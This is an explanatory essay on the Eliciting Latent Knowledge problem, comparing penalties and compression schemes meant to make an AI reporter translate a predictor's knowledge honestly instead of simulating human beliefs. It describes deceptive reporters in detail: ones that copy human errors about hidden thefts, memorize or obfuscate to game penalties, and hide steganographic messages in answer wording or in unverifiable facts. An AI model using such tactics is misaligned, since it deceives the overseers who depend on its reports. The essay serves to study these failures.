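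If the list has 1,000 positions and the order is random, any given position holds the claim about the guard on only 0.1% of nights, so the developer has to identify claims by their content. This requires some understanding of the internal language, but it may be easier than fully translating it. If the language uses the same symbol for "thinks that" in every claim about belief, the developer might find the symbol by comparing nights that differ only in what the guard saw, and then delete all the claims that contain it.

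But the predictor may have no separate symbol for the guard's beliefs. It could record that the guard will stay seated and that no alarm will sound, and a reporter could infer from this that the guard suspects nothing. Deleting everything that implies a belief would also delete much of the information an honest reporter needs to answer questions about the night.

### One variable for a fact and a belief

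People are usually right about simple matters, so a predictor can save space by using the same variable for a fact and for people's belief about it. Suppose the diamond is safe on half of all nights, and the guard is wrong about it on one night in 1,000, whether or not it is safe. Storing the fact and the belief separately takes two bits per night. Storing only one of them, with an efficiently encoded flag for the nights when they differ, takes about 1.01 bits on average.

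A predictor that stores the belief and the flag would represent three nights like this:

| Night | Stored belief | Mistake flag | Fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | Safe | 0 | Safe |
| Theft in plain view | Gone | 0 | Gone |
| Hidden theft | Safe | 1 | Gone |

The simulator reads the stored belief and repeats it. The translator has to read both the belief and the flag, because the fact isn't stored anywhere else. Preventing the reporter from reading the guard's belief would therefore make honesty impossible, and penalizing the number of variables it reads would favor the simulator. The substitution test can't distinguish the two reporters either. If the developer takes a case where a theft happens in plain view and replaces the stored belief with the one from a quiet night, both reporters switch from "gone" to "safe".

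A predictor could instead store the fact and the flag. The translator would then read one variable and the simulator would read two, so penalizing the number of variables would favor honesty. Both predictors make the same forecasts and take up the same amount of space. A developer who doesn't know which one training produced cannot tell whether the penalty will help or hurt.

A large network might use shared variables for ordinary situations and separate ones where deception is common. The penalty might then work on familiar kinds of deception but fail on a new kind that the predictor represents with a flag.

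### The human knowledge that honest answers need

The main danger discussed so far is that a regularizer might fail to penalize the simulator. It could also penalize the translator too heavily, because the translator needs a good deal of information about people to answer in their language.

A reporter that knows what people mean by "diamond", "in" and "vault" has information about what people will say. Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* uses figures of 10,000 bits for the honest head and 1,000 for the imitating head. With these figures, if a developer penalized each bit of information about people in the heads, but not in the human model that the imitating head points to, the honest head's penalty could be up to ten times the imitating head's.

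One reader of *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* added that choosing the words a human would use seems to require a fairly good understanding of how that person thinks. If only clearly worse answers are penalized, the reporter doesn't have to predict which words people would choose, but it still has to represent what the words mean.

Under ARC's standard for a counterexample, a wrong answer counts as dishonest only if the model understands the question. Christiano and colleagues treat a model's ability to predict human answers to almost any hypothetical question meant to clarify the terms as sufficient evidence of understanding. Removing that ability from the reporter might stop it from simulating people, but would also remove one of the best reasons to think it could answer honestly.

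Training a predictor without human data does not avoid the conflict. "Thoughts on Human Models" (Kumar and Garrabrant, MIRI) suggests that an AI trained in a procedurally generated virtual environment would be much less likely to model humans than one trained on human text and video. For the vault, this might mean training on simulated rooms with no people in them. The predictor would then have no human model to reuse, at least at first, but someone would still have to teach the reporter a human language. Kumar and Garrabrant also note that the aspects of human cognition that make a system useful may carry information about human preferences "in a hard to separate way".

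### Penalizing beliefs but not meanings

A more precise penalty would apply only to the translator's inference of what a person believes, not to its knowledge of language. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* gives a way to state this difference by dividing an idealized human's answer into the two steps we earlier called I and Q: inferring a probability distribution over states of the world from observations, and reading an answer off that distribution.

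Both reporters use Q, but only the simulator uses I. A penalty on I alone would leave the translator free to understand language.

In the small net for the vault, the translator needs definitions of theft and faked footage, but not the human's estimates of how likely each is. The simulator uses those estimates to infer its answer. Estimates like these could account for most of the complexity of a realistic human model, so a detector might have plenty to find.

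But meanings and rules are not fully independent. In the essay's formalization, Q takes a distribution over states in the human's world model, so the translator needs information about those states. Identifying which of the predictor's variables correspond to a robber may also require information about how people expect robbers to behave. Some words, such as "deceive" and "hide", refer directly to what someone believes. Restricting the reporter to plain questions about concrete objects avoids most of these words, but it doesn't remove the human's world model from the definition of f.

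Another option is to penalize the reporter for inferring a belief, but let it store any information about people. This is close to McCarter's proposal, because his detector looks at activations on particular inputs. A translator can encode how people use the word "safe" without inferring what a particular viewer thinks, so for questions about the diamond, this penalty could in principle leave the translator almost unaffected.

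The detector would still be difficult to train. If people's beliefs match the facts on 99% of nights, a detector can predict the belief with 99% accuracy from the translator's answer and 100% accuracy from the simulator's, a difference of only one percentage point. On a balanced set, where beliefs are wrong on half of the nights, the figures would be 50% and 100%.

Developers could create such a set by staging thefts that viewers misjudge. But if they know what happened on those nights, they can add them to the training data with correct labels, which penalizes a reporter that simulates the viewers without needing a detector. The remaining threat is a reporter that simulates the best-informed human available, and nobody has a set of nights on which that human is known to be wrong. This is a good reason to follow the Center's suggestion and use uncertainty instead. Even the best-informed human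 is unsure about some nights, and a reporter that computes that human's exact degree of doubt before answering "yes" would be suspicious, although that computation could also be obfuscated.

### How language models track characters' beliefs

Whether trained networks keep beliefs separate from facts is partly an empirical question. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct answer questions about what characters in a story believe.

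CausalToM is a dataset of simple stories. In a typical story, two characters work in a restaurant, and each fills a different opaque container with a different drink. The model then has to say what one of the characters believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character isn't aware of the contents. In one version, neither character knows what the other is doing. In another, the story states whether each character can see the other's actions.

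Prakash and colleagues propose that the models solve the first version in four steps:

1. The model gives each character, container and drink a marker that records whether it came first or second in the story.
2. At the word for each drink, it stores the markers of the character and container that go with it.
3. When the question names a character and a container, it uses their markers to find the marker of the matching drink.
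4. It uses the drink's marker to retrieve the word for the drink.

The third and fourth steps are "lookbacks", in which information at a later word directs the model's attention to matching information at an earlier one. To test the proposal, the researchers ran a model on two stories, copied some of its activations from one run into the other, and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. Each experiment used 80 cases that the model answered correctly when its activations were left unchanged.

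In one experiment, the original story mentioned beer and then coffee, and the right answer was "coffee". In the comparison story, the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. The researchers copied the activations at the last word of the prompt from the comparison story into the original. When they did this after layer 56 of the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the answer changed to "tea" in all 80 cases. When they did it between layers 34 and 52, the answer changed to "beer", the first drink in the original story, which was not the right answer to either story. This suggests that these middle layers contain an instruction to fetch the first drink, and that the model has not yet retrieved the drink itself.

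Intervening at the words for the drinks between layers 33 and 38 also changed the answer, which supports the second step. In several of these experiments, a small part of the activations was enough to produce the effect. When a story states that one character can see the other, the models form an additional marker for that relationship and use it to retrieve what the observed character knows. The researchers report that the mechanism generalizes to BigToM, a set of stories for testing reasoning about beliefs.

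These results give the separability premise some support, because the models represent who can see whom in a way that researchers can locate and change. A developer might use the visibility marker for a substitution test, changing whether the guard can see the theft and checking that the reporter's answer about the diamond stays the same. That would be much more precise than deleting all of the model's information about guards.

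The results also resemble the case in which a fact and a belief share a variable. In these stories, the word "beer" carries information about both what is in a container and what the character who filled it believes. The markers determine whose belief the model looks up. The main experiments don't show how the models store a false belief that conflicts with a fact, because a character who misses an event in CausalToM has no belief about the result. That conflict matters most for ELK, since a hidden theft leaves people confidently believing something false.

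The prompt described the characters, and the researchers knew which words to examine. A human simulator, however, would need a model of the people who wrote its training labels, and the input may not mention them. It might store this model in its weights and use it in every answer, without a visibility marker or a name for researchers to look for.

The sample is also too small to rule out rare failures. Even for stories drawn in the same way, 80 successes in 80 cases are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 4%. A search over thousands of plans could find these failures, especially if it favors plans for which the reporter's answer is that the diamond is safe.

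Such evidence can show that the premise holds for a particular model and task, which matters to a developer choosing penalties for that model. It cannot rule out ARC's counterexamples, which require only one plausible predictor without a separate human model. Finding a tangled representation in one network also would not prove that every method must fail on it. Christiano and colleagues thought that language models might mostly use human concepts that researchers have yet to decipher, but also that some of the models' thinking might be alien and become harder to understand as the models improve. Detailed studies of small tasks can reduce this uncertainty for existing models, but they provide much less evidence about far more capable ones.

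Training also gave the models that Prakash and colleagues studied no incentive to hide how they track beliefs, but a penalty would create one. A more direct test would be to train a reporter with a penalty on the markers the researchers found, and then use a different method to look for belief tracking elsewhere in the network. If the reporter still answered questions about the diamond by working out what people believe, the penalty would have moved the human model without removing it.

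## Using the reporter to shorten the description of the predictor

Penalizing human modelling requires developers to find a human model. Christiano and colleagues also propose a penalty that doesn't require this search, which measures how closely a reporter fits one particular predictor. They compare the direct translator to a dictionary. To decide whether a diamond is in the room, the translator might test whether the 38th and 187th nodes of the predictor's net have the same value. This test works only if those two nodes represent the right things, and the translator's tests for every other concept depend on the net in a similar way. Many changes to the net would therefore make the translator's answers meaningless.

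The human simulator needs only the plan and the footage. A developer could replace the rest of the predictor with a different model of the world, and as long as the new predictor output video in the same format, the simulator would still answer as a person would after watching it. We therefore learn a lot about a predictor from finding that a translator gives sensible answers when attached to it, but very little from finding the same about a simulator.

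### Counting compatible predictors

The specificity penalty expresses this difference as a number. Let N(r) be the number of predictors that reporter r works well with, which roughly means that its answers look plausible to a human given the predicted footage. Christiano and colleagues add the logarithm of N(r) to a penalty on complexity or computation time. If K(r) is the number of bits needed to describe the reporter, the version with complexity is

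R(r) = K(r) + log2 N(r)

Suppose a predictor takes 1,000 bits to describe, but only 16 predictors of that length work with a certain reporter. Once we have the reporter, we need only four more bits (the base-2 logarithm of 16) to specify which of the 16 is the real one. R(r) is therefore the length of a joint description of the reporter and the predictor. In this description, the reporter's parameters both define the reporter and supply information about the predictor.

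Let P be the length of the predictor's description on its own, and s(r) = P − log2 N(r) the number of bits that the reporter saves. Then

R(r) = K(r) + P − s(r)

and the translator has the smaller penalty if

s(translator) − s(simulator) > K(translator) − K(simulator)

Christiano's two-stage scheme used the same kind of saving, but there it shortened the description of the human model.

The translator also has an advantage that the formula leaves out. People judge whether the answers are plausible, and what they know doesn't count toward the length of the reporter's description. A translator doesn't have to record that diamonds stay where someone put them, because a human will reject answers in which diamonds move on their own. The simulator must include this knowledge to do its inference.

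### An account in bits

Some made-up figures show when the penalty helps. Suppose the translator takes 50,000 bits to describe and the simulator takes 10,000. A penalty on complexity alone then favors the simulator by 40,000 bits.

In the first case, the predictor consists of 5,000 separate rules of 200 bits each, or 1,000,000 bits in all. Attaching the translator constrains every rule, because the variables the translator reads have to behave as people expect diamonds, robbers and cameras to. Suppose this saves 12 bits per rule, or 60,000 bits in all. Attaching the simulator constrains the rules slightly, because a human would find its answers odd if the footage were bizarre enough. Suppose this saves one bit per rule, or 5,000 bits in all.

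In the second case, the predictor has only five rules of 200 bits each and applies them repeatedly across an enormous net. With the same savings per rule, the translator saves 60 bits and the simulator saves 5.

| Predictor | Reporter | Reporter's bits | Predictor's bits | Saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 bits | Translator | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 60,000 | 990,000 |
| 1,000,000 bits | Simulator | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 1,005,000 |
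| 1,000 bits | Translator | 50,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 50,940 |
| 1,000 bits | Simulator | 10,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 10,995 |

The penalty favors the honest translator in the first case and the dishonest reporter in the second. The first result depends on the assumed savings. If the translator saved only eight bits per rule, its total would be 1,010,000 bits and it would lose. No assumption about savings could reverse the second result, because a reporter cannot save more bits than the predictor contains. Before savings, the translator's total is 40,000 bits higher than the dishonest reporter's, so it cannot win with any predictor shorter than that.

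Christiano and colleagues see significant promise in the penalty when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which they say seems to be the typical case. They would use it in a practical attempt to elicit latent knowledge, along with penalties on complexity and computation time. The extra term for circuit size discussed earlier is similar but counts logic gates instead of bits.

### Searching for the simplest compatible predictor

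Nobody could count all the predictors that work with a given reporter. Christiano and colleagues instead estimate the number from how complex a predictor has to be to work with it. In simplified form, their algorithm is:

```
inconsistency(predictor, reporter):
    before, plan = a training example
    z = latent state the predictor generates from before and plan
    after = footage the predictor generates from z
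    question = one a human can answer with confidence
    answer = reporter(question, z)
    return answer_loss(answer), as judged by a human

specificity_penalty(reporter):
    define L(p) = inconsistency(p, reporter) + complexity(p)
    alternative = minimize L, starting from the real predictor
    return L(real predictor) - L(alternative) + complexity(reporter)
```

Complexity here is the sum of the squares of a network's parameters. The search starts from the real predictor and simplifies it as much as possible while the reporter's answers still make sense. The simplified predictor doesn't have to forecast real footage accurately, because the human judges the answers against the footage it generates.

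If the real predictor and the alternative are equally consistent with the reporter, the penalty reduces to

complexity(real predictor) − complexity(alternative) + complexity(reporter)

The penalty includes all of the reporter's own complexity, plus any complexity the real predictor has beyond the minimum that consistency requires. A simulator should work with a very simple alternative predictor, so its penalty should include most of the real predictor's complexity. A translator should need an alternative predictor with much of the real one's structure.

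A weak test of consistency would remove this difference. The simplest predictor might be one that predicts with certainty that nothing interesting will ever happen. It would forecast an undisturbed vault every night, and both reporters could truthfully say that the diamond is on the pedestal. Christiano and colleagues therefore think the test needs to cover conditional probabilities as well as individual answers. For example, people believe that a block will probably be in the same place a moment later, and they have expectations about what follows a break-in. A predictor that rules out interesting events fails such a test because it gives far too low a probability to almost every event.

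Christiano and colleagues have no general recipe for this test. A human might know only that one event makes another more likely, or that a probability lies somewhere between 0.2 and 0.6. The test must tolerate human mistakes without becoming trivial, and somebody has to choose the situations over which to measure the probabilities. They set these problems aside because they don't think any of their current proposals fails mainly for lack of a good definition of consistency.

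Starting the search over at every training step would also take a lot of compute, so in practice developers would train the alternative alongside the real predictor and reuse it from one step to the next. The penalty is small when the search fails to simplify the predictor, so training could favor a reporter that makes the search intractable. Reusing the alternative makes this harder. Christiano and colleagues think a real algorithm would have to measure how much the reporter compresses each step of the predictor's training, rather than only the finished predictor.

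Using the simplest alternative as a proxy for the number of alternatives creates another loophole. Suppose a simulator can read the predictor's length and answers nonsense whenever the predictor is shorter than 1,000,000 bits, a threshold that takes about 20 bits to store. The search then finds no compatible predictor shorter than the real one, so the simulator's penalty is only 10,020, while the translator's is at least 50,000 even if it determines the predictor completely. But the simulator provides almost no information about the predictor, because there are 2^1,000,000 descriptions of that length, and a penalty based on the true count would give it no credit.

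Developers could close this loophole by padding short alternatives with random, unused parts, so that the reporter can't identify them by their length. In the pseudocode, the reporter receives only the latent state, not the predictor's parameters. This makes the trick harder but may not prevent it, because the latent variables could carry traces of the size or style of the network that produced them.

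### Memorizing a simple predictor

Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample that applies even to an exact count. A simulator can store a description of the predictor and check whether the predictor it is attached to matches. If so, it answers as a human would, and otherwise it gives nonsense answers. This simulator works with exactly one predictor, so log2 N(r) is zero, the smallest possible value.

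The comparison takes little computation. Before each answer, the reporter can check one randomly chosen detail of the predictor. If the predictor differs from the stored description, some checks fail and the reporter gives nonsense answers to those questions, which is enough to make it inconsistent. With a few checks per question, the reporter could easily be more sensitive to the predictor's details than the translator is.

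Memorizing adds to the reporter's complexity. With the million-bit predictor, a simulator that stores the whole description takes 1,010,000 bits, which is more than the translator's total of 990,000. With the 1,000-bit predictor, the simulator takes 11,000 bits, while the translator takes at least 50,000.

This counterexample also explains why a developer can't ensure an honest reporter by giving specificity more weight. If we multiply log2 N(r) by 1,000 in the second case, the plain simulator's penalty rises to 1,005,000 and the translator's to 990,000, so the translator's is now the lower of the two. But the memorizing simulator's penalty stays at 11,000. Giving specificity too little weight can also favor a simulator. At half weight in the first case, the translator's penalty is 520,000 and the plain simulator's is 507,500. Christiano and colleagues specify that complexity and specificity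 must have equal weight, which also makes their sum the length of a joint description.

A predictor with a 1,000-bit description can still be a huge net if the same parameters recur throughout it. A low-level model of physics, for example, may contain a vast number of atoms that all obey the same few laws. The translator has to recognize a diamond among those atoms, which could require a long definition and a lot of computation. A single predictor of this kind could therefore defeat the penalties on complexity, computation time and specificity together.

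The rules of the Game of Life have to cover only 18 combinations (a live or dead cell with zero to eight live neighbors), so 18 bits are enough to specify them. The translator may need about a million bits to store a single irregular pattern of a million cells. But knowing the translator could save at most 18 bits on the rules, although it might save more on the predictor's beliefs about the grid's starting state.

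Two entrants in the 2022 contest proposed penalizing reporters that a developer can easily transform into ones that work with many predictors. This would penalize the memorizing simulator, because deleting its check produces a simulator that works with almost any predictor. The Alignment Research Center replied that an obfuscated version of the memorizing simulator avoids this penalty, because removing its check would be as hard as learning a human simulator from scratch.

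In the second case, if obfuscation adds 20,000 bits, the memorizing simulator needs 31,000 bits, which is still fewer than the translator needs. A stricter definition of "easily" wouldn't help much. A developer can turn any reporter into a simulator by discarding it and writing a simulator from scratch in 10,000 bits, so a test that allowed changes that large would penalize the translator too.

### Letting consistency choose the translator

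A simple predictor leaves little to compress, but the translator is still long. Christiano and colleagues suggest using consistency to shorten the translator too. Training would specify only part of the reporter, and a second search would fill in the rest so that the answers are consistent. Training would adjust the first part based on how well the completed reporter answers questions. The proposal generalizes Christiano's two-stage scheme.

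One example is a predictor that reasons about quarks. A person couldn't say which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, but they know that diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle. The reporter stores a description of a family of functions that includes a diamond classifier, rather than the classifier itself. The search then looks for a member of the family that fits what people know.

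This search could take fewer bits than simulation because the simulator has to contain everything a human believes about diamonds, while the search needs only enough facts to single out the right function. The remaining facts are then a check on the result. If a function chosen because it picks out rare, hard things also picks out sparkly ones, that is evidence that it detects diamonds.

Suppose, in the second case, that describing the family takes 3,000 of the translator's 50,000 bits and that choosing the right member would ordinarily take the other 47,000. If consistency removes all but 2^2,000 of the candidates, the choice takes only 2,000 bits. Adding 1,000 for the predictor gives 6,000 bits in all, compared with about 11,000 for the simulator. Christiano and colleagues think that combining this method with the specificity penalty could plausibly make the predictor and translator together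 less complex than the predictor and simulator. The two savings can't simply be added together, because both come from the condition that the answers make sense and so may overlap.

The reporter could include the facts in its own specification, which would then amount to a learning algorithm for the search to run, but this makes the reporter longer. Alternatively, it could leave gaps for the search to fill with whatever a human overseer judges consistent, but the search would then depend on human judgements throughout. Either way, the reporter can complete a long search before anyone asks it a question and then reuse the result.

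The main difficulty with both ways is that the human simulator is also consistent with what people believe, since it works by finding stories people would accept. If the family includes the simulator, the search may return it instead of the translator. The family must therefore exclude the simulator and still have a description short enough to preserve the advantage. In the example, that description could take up to about 8,000 bits before the simulator became the shorter option, which leaves 5,000 bits for a rule that excludes the simulator.

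The Game of Life shows how hard it is to write such a rule. A developer might allow only functions that use the cells at the place and time the question is about. This excludes a simulator that needs the whole history of observations, but it still allows a function that guesses the object from the number of live cells in that area. That function would mistake churning soup for a wall if their counts matched. The rule also depends on the predictor storing facts by place and time, which other predictors may not do.

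Christiano and colleagues hope that machine learning could find a suitable family of functions. Training could learn a regularizer that penalizes some functions more than others, rather than applying an all-or-nothing rule, and the regularizer's own complexity would also be penalized. They consider this the proposal's main advantage, because people would no longer have to design by hand the penalty that separates translation from simulation. But nobody has shown that there is a suitable family for training to find. They regard the approach as something to try if no better solution is found, and say that it provides little reassurance that the problem can be solved.

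### Whether a predictor that contains humans can be simple

One reply to the memorizing simulator is that a useful predictor could never be as simple as the counterexample requires. The laws of physics may be short, but the predictor also needs a description of how the world is likely to start out. It must give high probability to rooms containing the particular configurations of atoms that make up people. This description has to include all of the predictor's information about human psychology, so it must be long, which would seem to give the translator plenty to compress.

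Christiano and colleagues are skeptical that this helps, because the simulator compresses the human part of the predictor as well as the translator does. Both reporters fully specify how humans answer questions, so either one supplies that part of the predictor's description. The translator therefore has to offset its extra complexity by shortening the description of the rest of the predictor, as it would if the predictor contained no people.

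Suppose we add 9,000 bits to the second predictor to describe how people answer questions, for a total of 10,000. Each reporter saves those 9,000 bits in addition to its earlier saving:

translator: 50,000 + 10,000 − 9,060 = 50,940

simulator: 10,000 + 10,000 − 9,005 = 10,995

These are the same totals as before. Christiano and colleagues expect other attempts to exploit the predictor's knowledge of humans to end in "treading water" as well. They also point out that the predictor might describe people indirectly, by starting from simpler conditions in which humans evolve or by containing a learning process that produces them from simpler data. Such a predictor could have a short description after all, but it would introduce the separate problem of optimization inside the model.

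Their answer covers only the part of the predictor that determines how people answer questions. A predictor of real footage also has to represent the building, the street outside, the guards' routines and much else. If that takes another 500,000 bits, the predictor is no longer simple, and the translator could win by saving 40,000 more of those bits than the simulator does.

It isn't obvious that the translator would shorten the predictor's description that much. Consistency with human judgements can constrain only facts that people know something about, so it wouldn't help describe the wiring inside a wall that nobody has seen. Facts plainly visible in the footage might help the simulator almost as much as the translator, since both must give plausible answers about them. The translator's advantage therefore has to come from how the predictor represents things that people understand but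 the footage leaves uncertain. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this is enough to make the penalty work in the worst case, but they say that "the question isn't completely settled".

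## Passing the predictor's state through a compressed code

The specificity penalty uses the reporter to shorten the description of the whole predictor. Other entries in ARC's 2022 contest work with only the predictor's state on a single night at the vault. One group of these entries compresses that state into a short code before the reporter sees it. Another leaves the state unchanged and rewards the reporter when its answers help a different AI system guess the state.

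### A code that answers questions but hides the picture

The Alignment Research Center credits the compression idea to Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, and to an entrant who went by "P". Developers choose a large set of questions, S, and train a new model, the compressor, to convert the predictor's state into a code, Z. The reporter receives only Z and the question, so Z has to contain enough information to answer every question in S.

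An honest answer may need very little information, such as where the diamond is and whether the camera works. Predicting what a viewer will believe can require details of the footage, such as a flicker at the edge of a fake screen. If the compressor discards those details, the reporter can't predict what the viewer will conclude, and it may do best by describing what happened.

There are two ways to make the compressor discard them. Write A for the answer loss of the compressor and reporter together. The developer can penalize the length of the code,

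L = A + λ × (average number of bits in Z)

or penalize what the code reveals about the observations,

L = A − μ × (reconstructor's error)

where the reconstructor is a further model that learns to predict the observations from Z. The compressor then learns to make it fail. The length penalty applies to every bit equally, including bits that have nothing to do with the footage. The reconstruction penalty applies only to bits that help to redraw the footage. Neither weight can be too large, because an empty code is the shortest and reveals nothing, but it also answers nothing. Even an honest code gives something away, since "the diamond is on the pedestal" tells the reconstructor that the camera probably shows a diamond.

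Limiting which activations the reporter reads works poorly when the predictor stores facts in unpredictable places. A compressor avoids this problem because it can search the whole state and write what it finds in a fixed format.

The length penalty is a version of the information bottleneck, a standard method in machine learning. Dubois, Kiela and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Optimal Representations with the Decodable Information Bottleneck*, describe the traditional method as compressing inputs while retaining information about the targets, without regard to the decoder that will read the code. They argue that generalization depends closely on that decoder, though in the ELK version the encoder is the greater worry.

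### How the compressor can copy human errors

The compressor reads everything, including the predicted footage, so it can simulate the human itself and put the conclusions in Z. Hiding the footage from the reporter doesn't help if the compressor does this. If S contains only the question of whether the diamond is safe, the truth and the human's belief each take one bit, and these bits are the same on the training nights.

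With more questions, simulation can produce the shorter code. In the Center's counterexample, the compressor computes the human's probability distribution over possible worlds, groups the worlds that give the same answers to S, and uses the most efficient code for that distribution. This code uses log2(1/p) bits for an outcome with probability p, so likelier outcomes get shorter codes.

Suppose that on some nights the predictor gives camera tampering a probability of 1 in 2, while the human, after watching ordinary-looking footage, gives it 1 in 100. Tampering occurs in half the states the predictor generates for those nights. In a code built for the human's beliefs, "no tampering" takes log2(1/0.99) = 0.0145 bits and "tampering" takes log2(1/0.01) = 6.64 bits. (Codes can use fractions of a bit by encoding many facts together.) The averages are as follows.

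| What Z records | Whose probabilities set the code | Average bits per night |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | The predictor's | 1.00 |
| What happened | The human's | 3.33 |
| A world drawn from the human's beliefs | The human's | 0.08 |

Over 1,000 such nights, a truthful code needs about 1,000 bits and the code for the human's beliefs needs about 81. The second code reports tampering on about ten nights instead of 500, and there need not have been any tampering on those ten. If the reporter may answer with a probability, the compressor can use almost no space by writing "1 in 100" every night, since the message never changes.

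The length penalty therefore favors repeating the human's mistake. The reconstruction penalty doesn't correct this, because the code contains no information about the footage beyond what follows from the answers to S. The Center considers this encoding substantially better than any that would help direct translation, because it can omit everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to a human.

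### Why the shortest code may be out of reach

The counterexample assumes that the compressor can find this code. The most naive method lists every possible world, works out how probable the human would consider each one, and adds up the probabilities for each set of answers. If a world consists of 100 yes-or-no facts, there are about 10^30 worlds, and a computer that checked 10^18 of them per second would need roughly 40,000 years for one night. The direct translator doesn't need this list because it looks up the facts in the one state the predictor has produced.

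If the human considered the 100 facts independent, the compressor could take a shortcut and encode each fact separately, in 100 small steps. But footage makes the human's beliefs about the facts depend on each other, as it did when tampering and protection were rival explanations for a diamond that looked safe. The compressor could still encode one fact at a time, updating the probabilities of the rest after each one, but each update is an inference problem that may itself be hard.

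If no shortcut works well enough, the direct translator might be the best compression that training can find. The Center grants that it is unclear whether the counterexample is computationally feasible, and that the bottleneck "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder". To defeat the proposal, one has to assume both that human simulation is simpler and faster than translation and that the optimal code can be approximated with little computation.

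The proposal won a prize because breaking it required that extra assumption. The Alignment Research Center gave prizes to entries that, in its judgement, survived all the counterexamples it had listed so far. Counterexamples posted in the comments during the contest joined that list, and later entries had to deal with them. A prize therefore meant that breaking the proposal took a new pessimistic assumption, not that the proposal solved ELK in the worst case. Of the contest's 197 proposals, 32 met this standard.

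In practice, the Center expects the best compressor to use something like direct translation in some places and something more like imitation in others. The tampering example gives a reason to worry about where it would imitate. Imitation saves the most bits when people are confident and the predictor is not, as happens in a well-concealed theft.

### Answers that help another AI

Direct translation also conveys a lot of information about the world in a few answers, and the second family of proposals tries to reward this. The crudest version rewards the reporter for varying its answers. If two nights have identical footage but the diamond is safe on only one, a human simulator gives the same answer for both, while the direct translator gives different answers.

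A dishonest reporter can vary its answers too. It scrambles the predictor's state and uses the result as a random number to pick one of the worlds that a human would consider possible after seeing the footage. It then answers every question as if that world were real. Its answers change with the predictor's state but have no connection to what the state represents. This randomized simulation is much simpler and faster than translation whenever ordinary simulation is.

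The obvious repair is to reward only information that someone can use. The developer trains a helper, a separate model that sees the reporter's answers and performs some task with them, and adds its error to the reporter's loss:

L(r) = A(r) + λ × (helper's error given r's answers)

In the most common version, the helper guesses the predictor's activations. In other versions, it forecasts later observations, tampers with sensors or defends them. The helper may receive a few answers or question the reporter until it has a nearly complete picture of the world in human terms. The Alignment Research Center credits sixteen entrants and teams, including Carl Shulman, Mary Phuong and Simon Skade, with versions of this strategy, more than for any other strategy.

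The helper must have limited computing power because random answers do contain information. Suppose the predictor's state is 100 bits long and the reporter scrambles it into 20 bits that select a world. A helper given the scrambling procedure could in principle rule out all but about one in a million states. But 2^80 states would remain, and unless the scrambling has some exploitable structure, the helper could find what they have in common only by trying an enormous number of candidates. With ordinary computing power, it would do no better than with no answers. If the reporter's answer is instead that the diamond is in the robber's bag, the helper can immediately guess the activations that represent the bag and the empty pedestal.

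This last step assumes that the helper knows which activations represent a bag. It has to learn the translation in reverse, from human concepts to the predictor's variables, and that may be as complicated as the translation the developer wanted. A helper too weak to learn it could make little use of honest answers, so the reward would give the reporter no reason to be honest.

### Hidden messages

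A reporter and a helper that train together can also develop a private code, hiding messages in the wording of ordinary answers (steganography). For example, "The diamond is gone" and "The diamond is no longer there" mean the same thing. If the reporter can choose among eight phrasings for each answer, it can add three bits to every answer without changing the meaning. Over 1,000 yes-or-no answers, the phrasings can carry 3,000 bits, compared with at most 1,000 for the meanings. A human simulator could give the human's answers and use the phrasings to send the helper the activations that the helper has to guess.

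Even if the wording is fixed, the reporter can also pass information through questions that people can't answer, since it can give either "yes" or "no". If the true answer is "yes" on 90% of nights, honest answers carry about 0.47 bits each, while answers that follow a code can carry a full bit. Honest answers can carry as much as coded ones only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely to be true.

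The Center believes that such channels are essentially always available and that the conventions for reading them are computationally simple. It gave honorable mentions rather than prizes to entries that these channels could defeat. *ELK sub note taking in internal rollouts* describes an entry whose reporter had to be useful to the AI system that contained it, and accepts that hidden information in human-seeming language is the proposal's biggest flaw.

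Entrants suggested several repairs. The developer can fairly easily remove wording as a channel by stripping out everything except the meaning, or by asking only questions with a few fixed answers. The developer can also restrict the channel in the answers themselves by requiring them to be consistent with each other. If 50 facts determine the answers to 1,000 questions, a consistent reporter can send at most 50 bits instead of 1,000.

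Consistency also makes messages harder to write. To send a particular 40-bit message, a reporter could draw worlds from the human's beliefs until one happened to encode it, but this would take about 2^40 draws, or a trillion. Honest answers don't require this search, so a penalty on computation time would now favor them.

Another suggestion was to use several reporters, because each would probably invent a different code. The note-taking entry proposed giving one agent's notes to another, so that information in a private code would be lost, but predicted that the agents would eventually converge on a shared code, with more difficulty. Another entry proposed passing messages through a randomized row of reporters, as in a game of telephone. Both ideas would delay a shared code, but neither would make training favor an honest one.

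### Messages in facts that nobody can check

In the harder counterexample, the reporter gets around the search by describing a single consistent world that a human would find plausible and hiding its message in facts that the observations don't determine. The Center's simplest example is the dark side of the moon. Nothing the cameras record depends on what is happening there, so the reporter can describe it in any way without contradicting its other answers.

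The developer can fix that example by not asking about the moon. But a vault scene has unobserved facts too, such as whether the guard in the corridor is sitting or standing, which pocket the robber's keys are in, and what lies behind a screen. If 20 of these are independent and each has two answers that the human considers equally likely, the reporter can encode a 20-bit message directly in its answers, without drawing a million worlds to find one that fits.

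The human's uncertainty about the answers limits how much of a message they can contain. If developers check many nights together and expect tampering on 1% of them, a reporter that matches this rate can hide only 0.08 bits per night in its answers about tampering. If the human thinks tampering is as likely as not, each answer can carry a full bit. The reporter might then store part of the message here too, saying that someone has tampered with the camera when the next bit is a one and denying it when the next bit is a zero.

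The Center points out that wherever tampering is plausible, observations must leave many facts undetermined, so the cases in which people most need an honest answer also offer the most room for messages. It still regards the counterexample as a substantive extra assumption, because encoding a message may be intractable in a realistic world where the undetermined facts are not independent. Proposals that blocked the simpler messages therefore won prizes.

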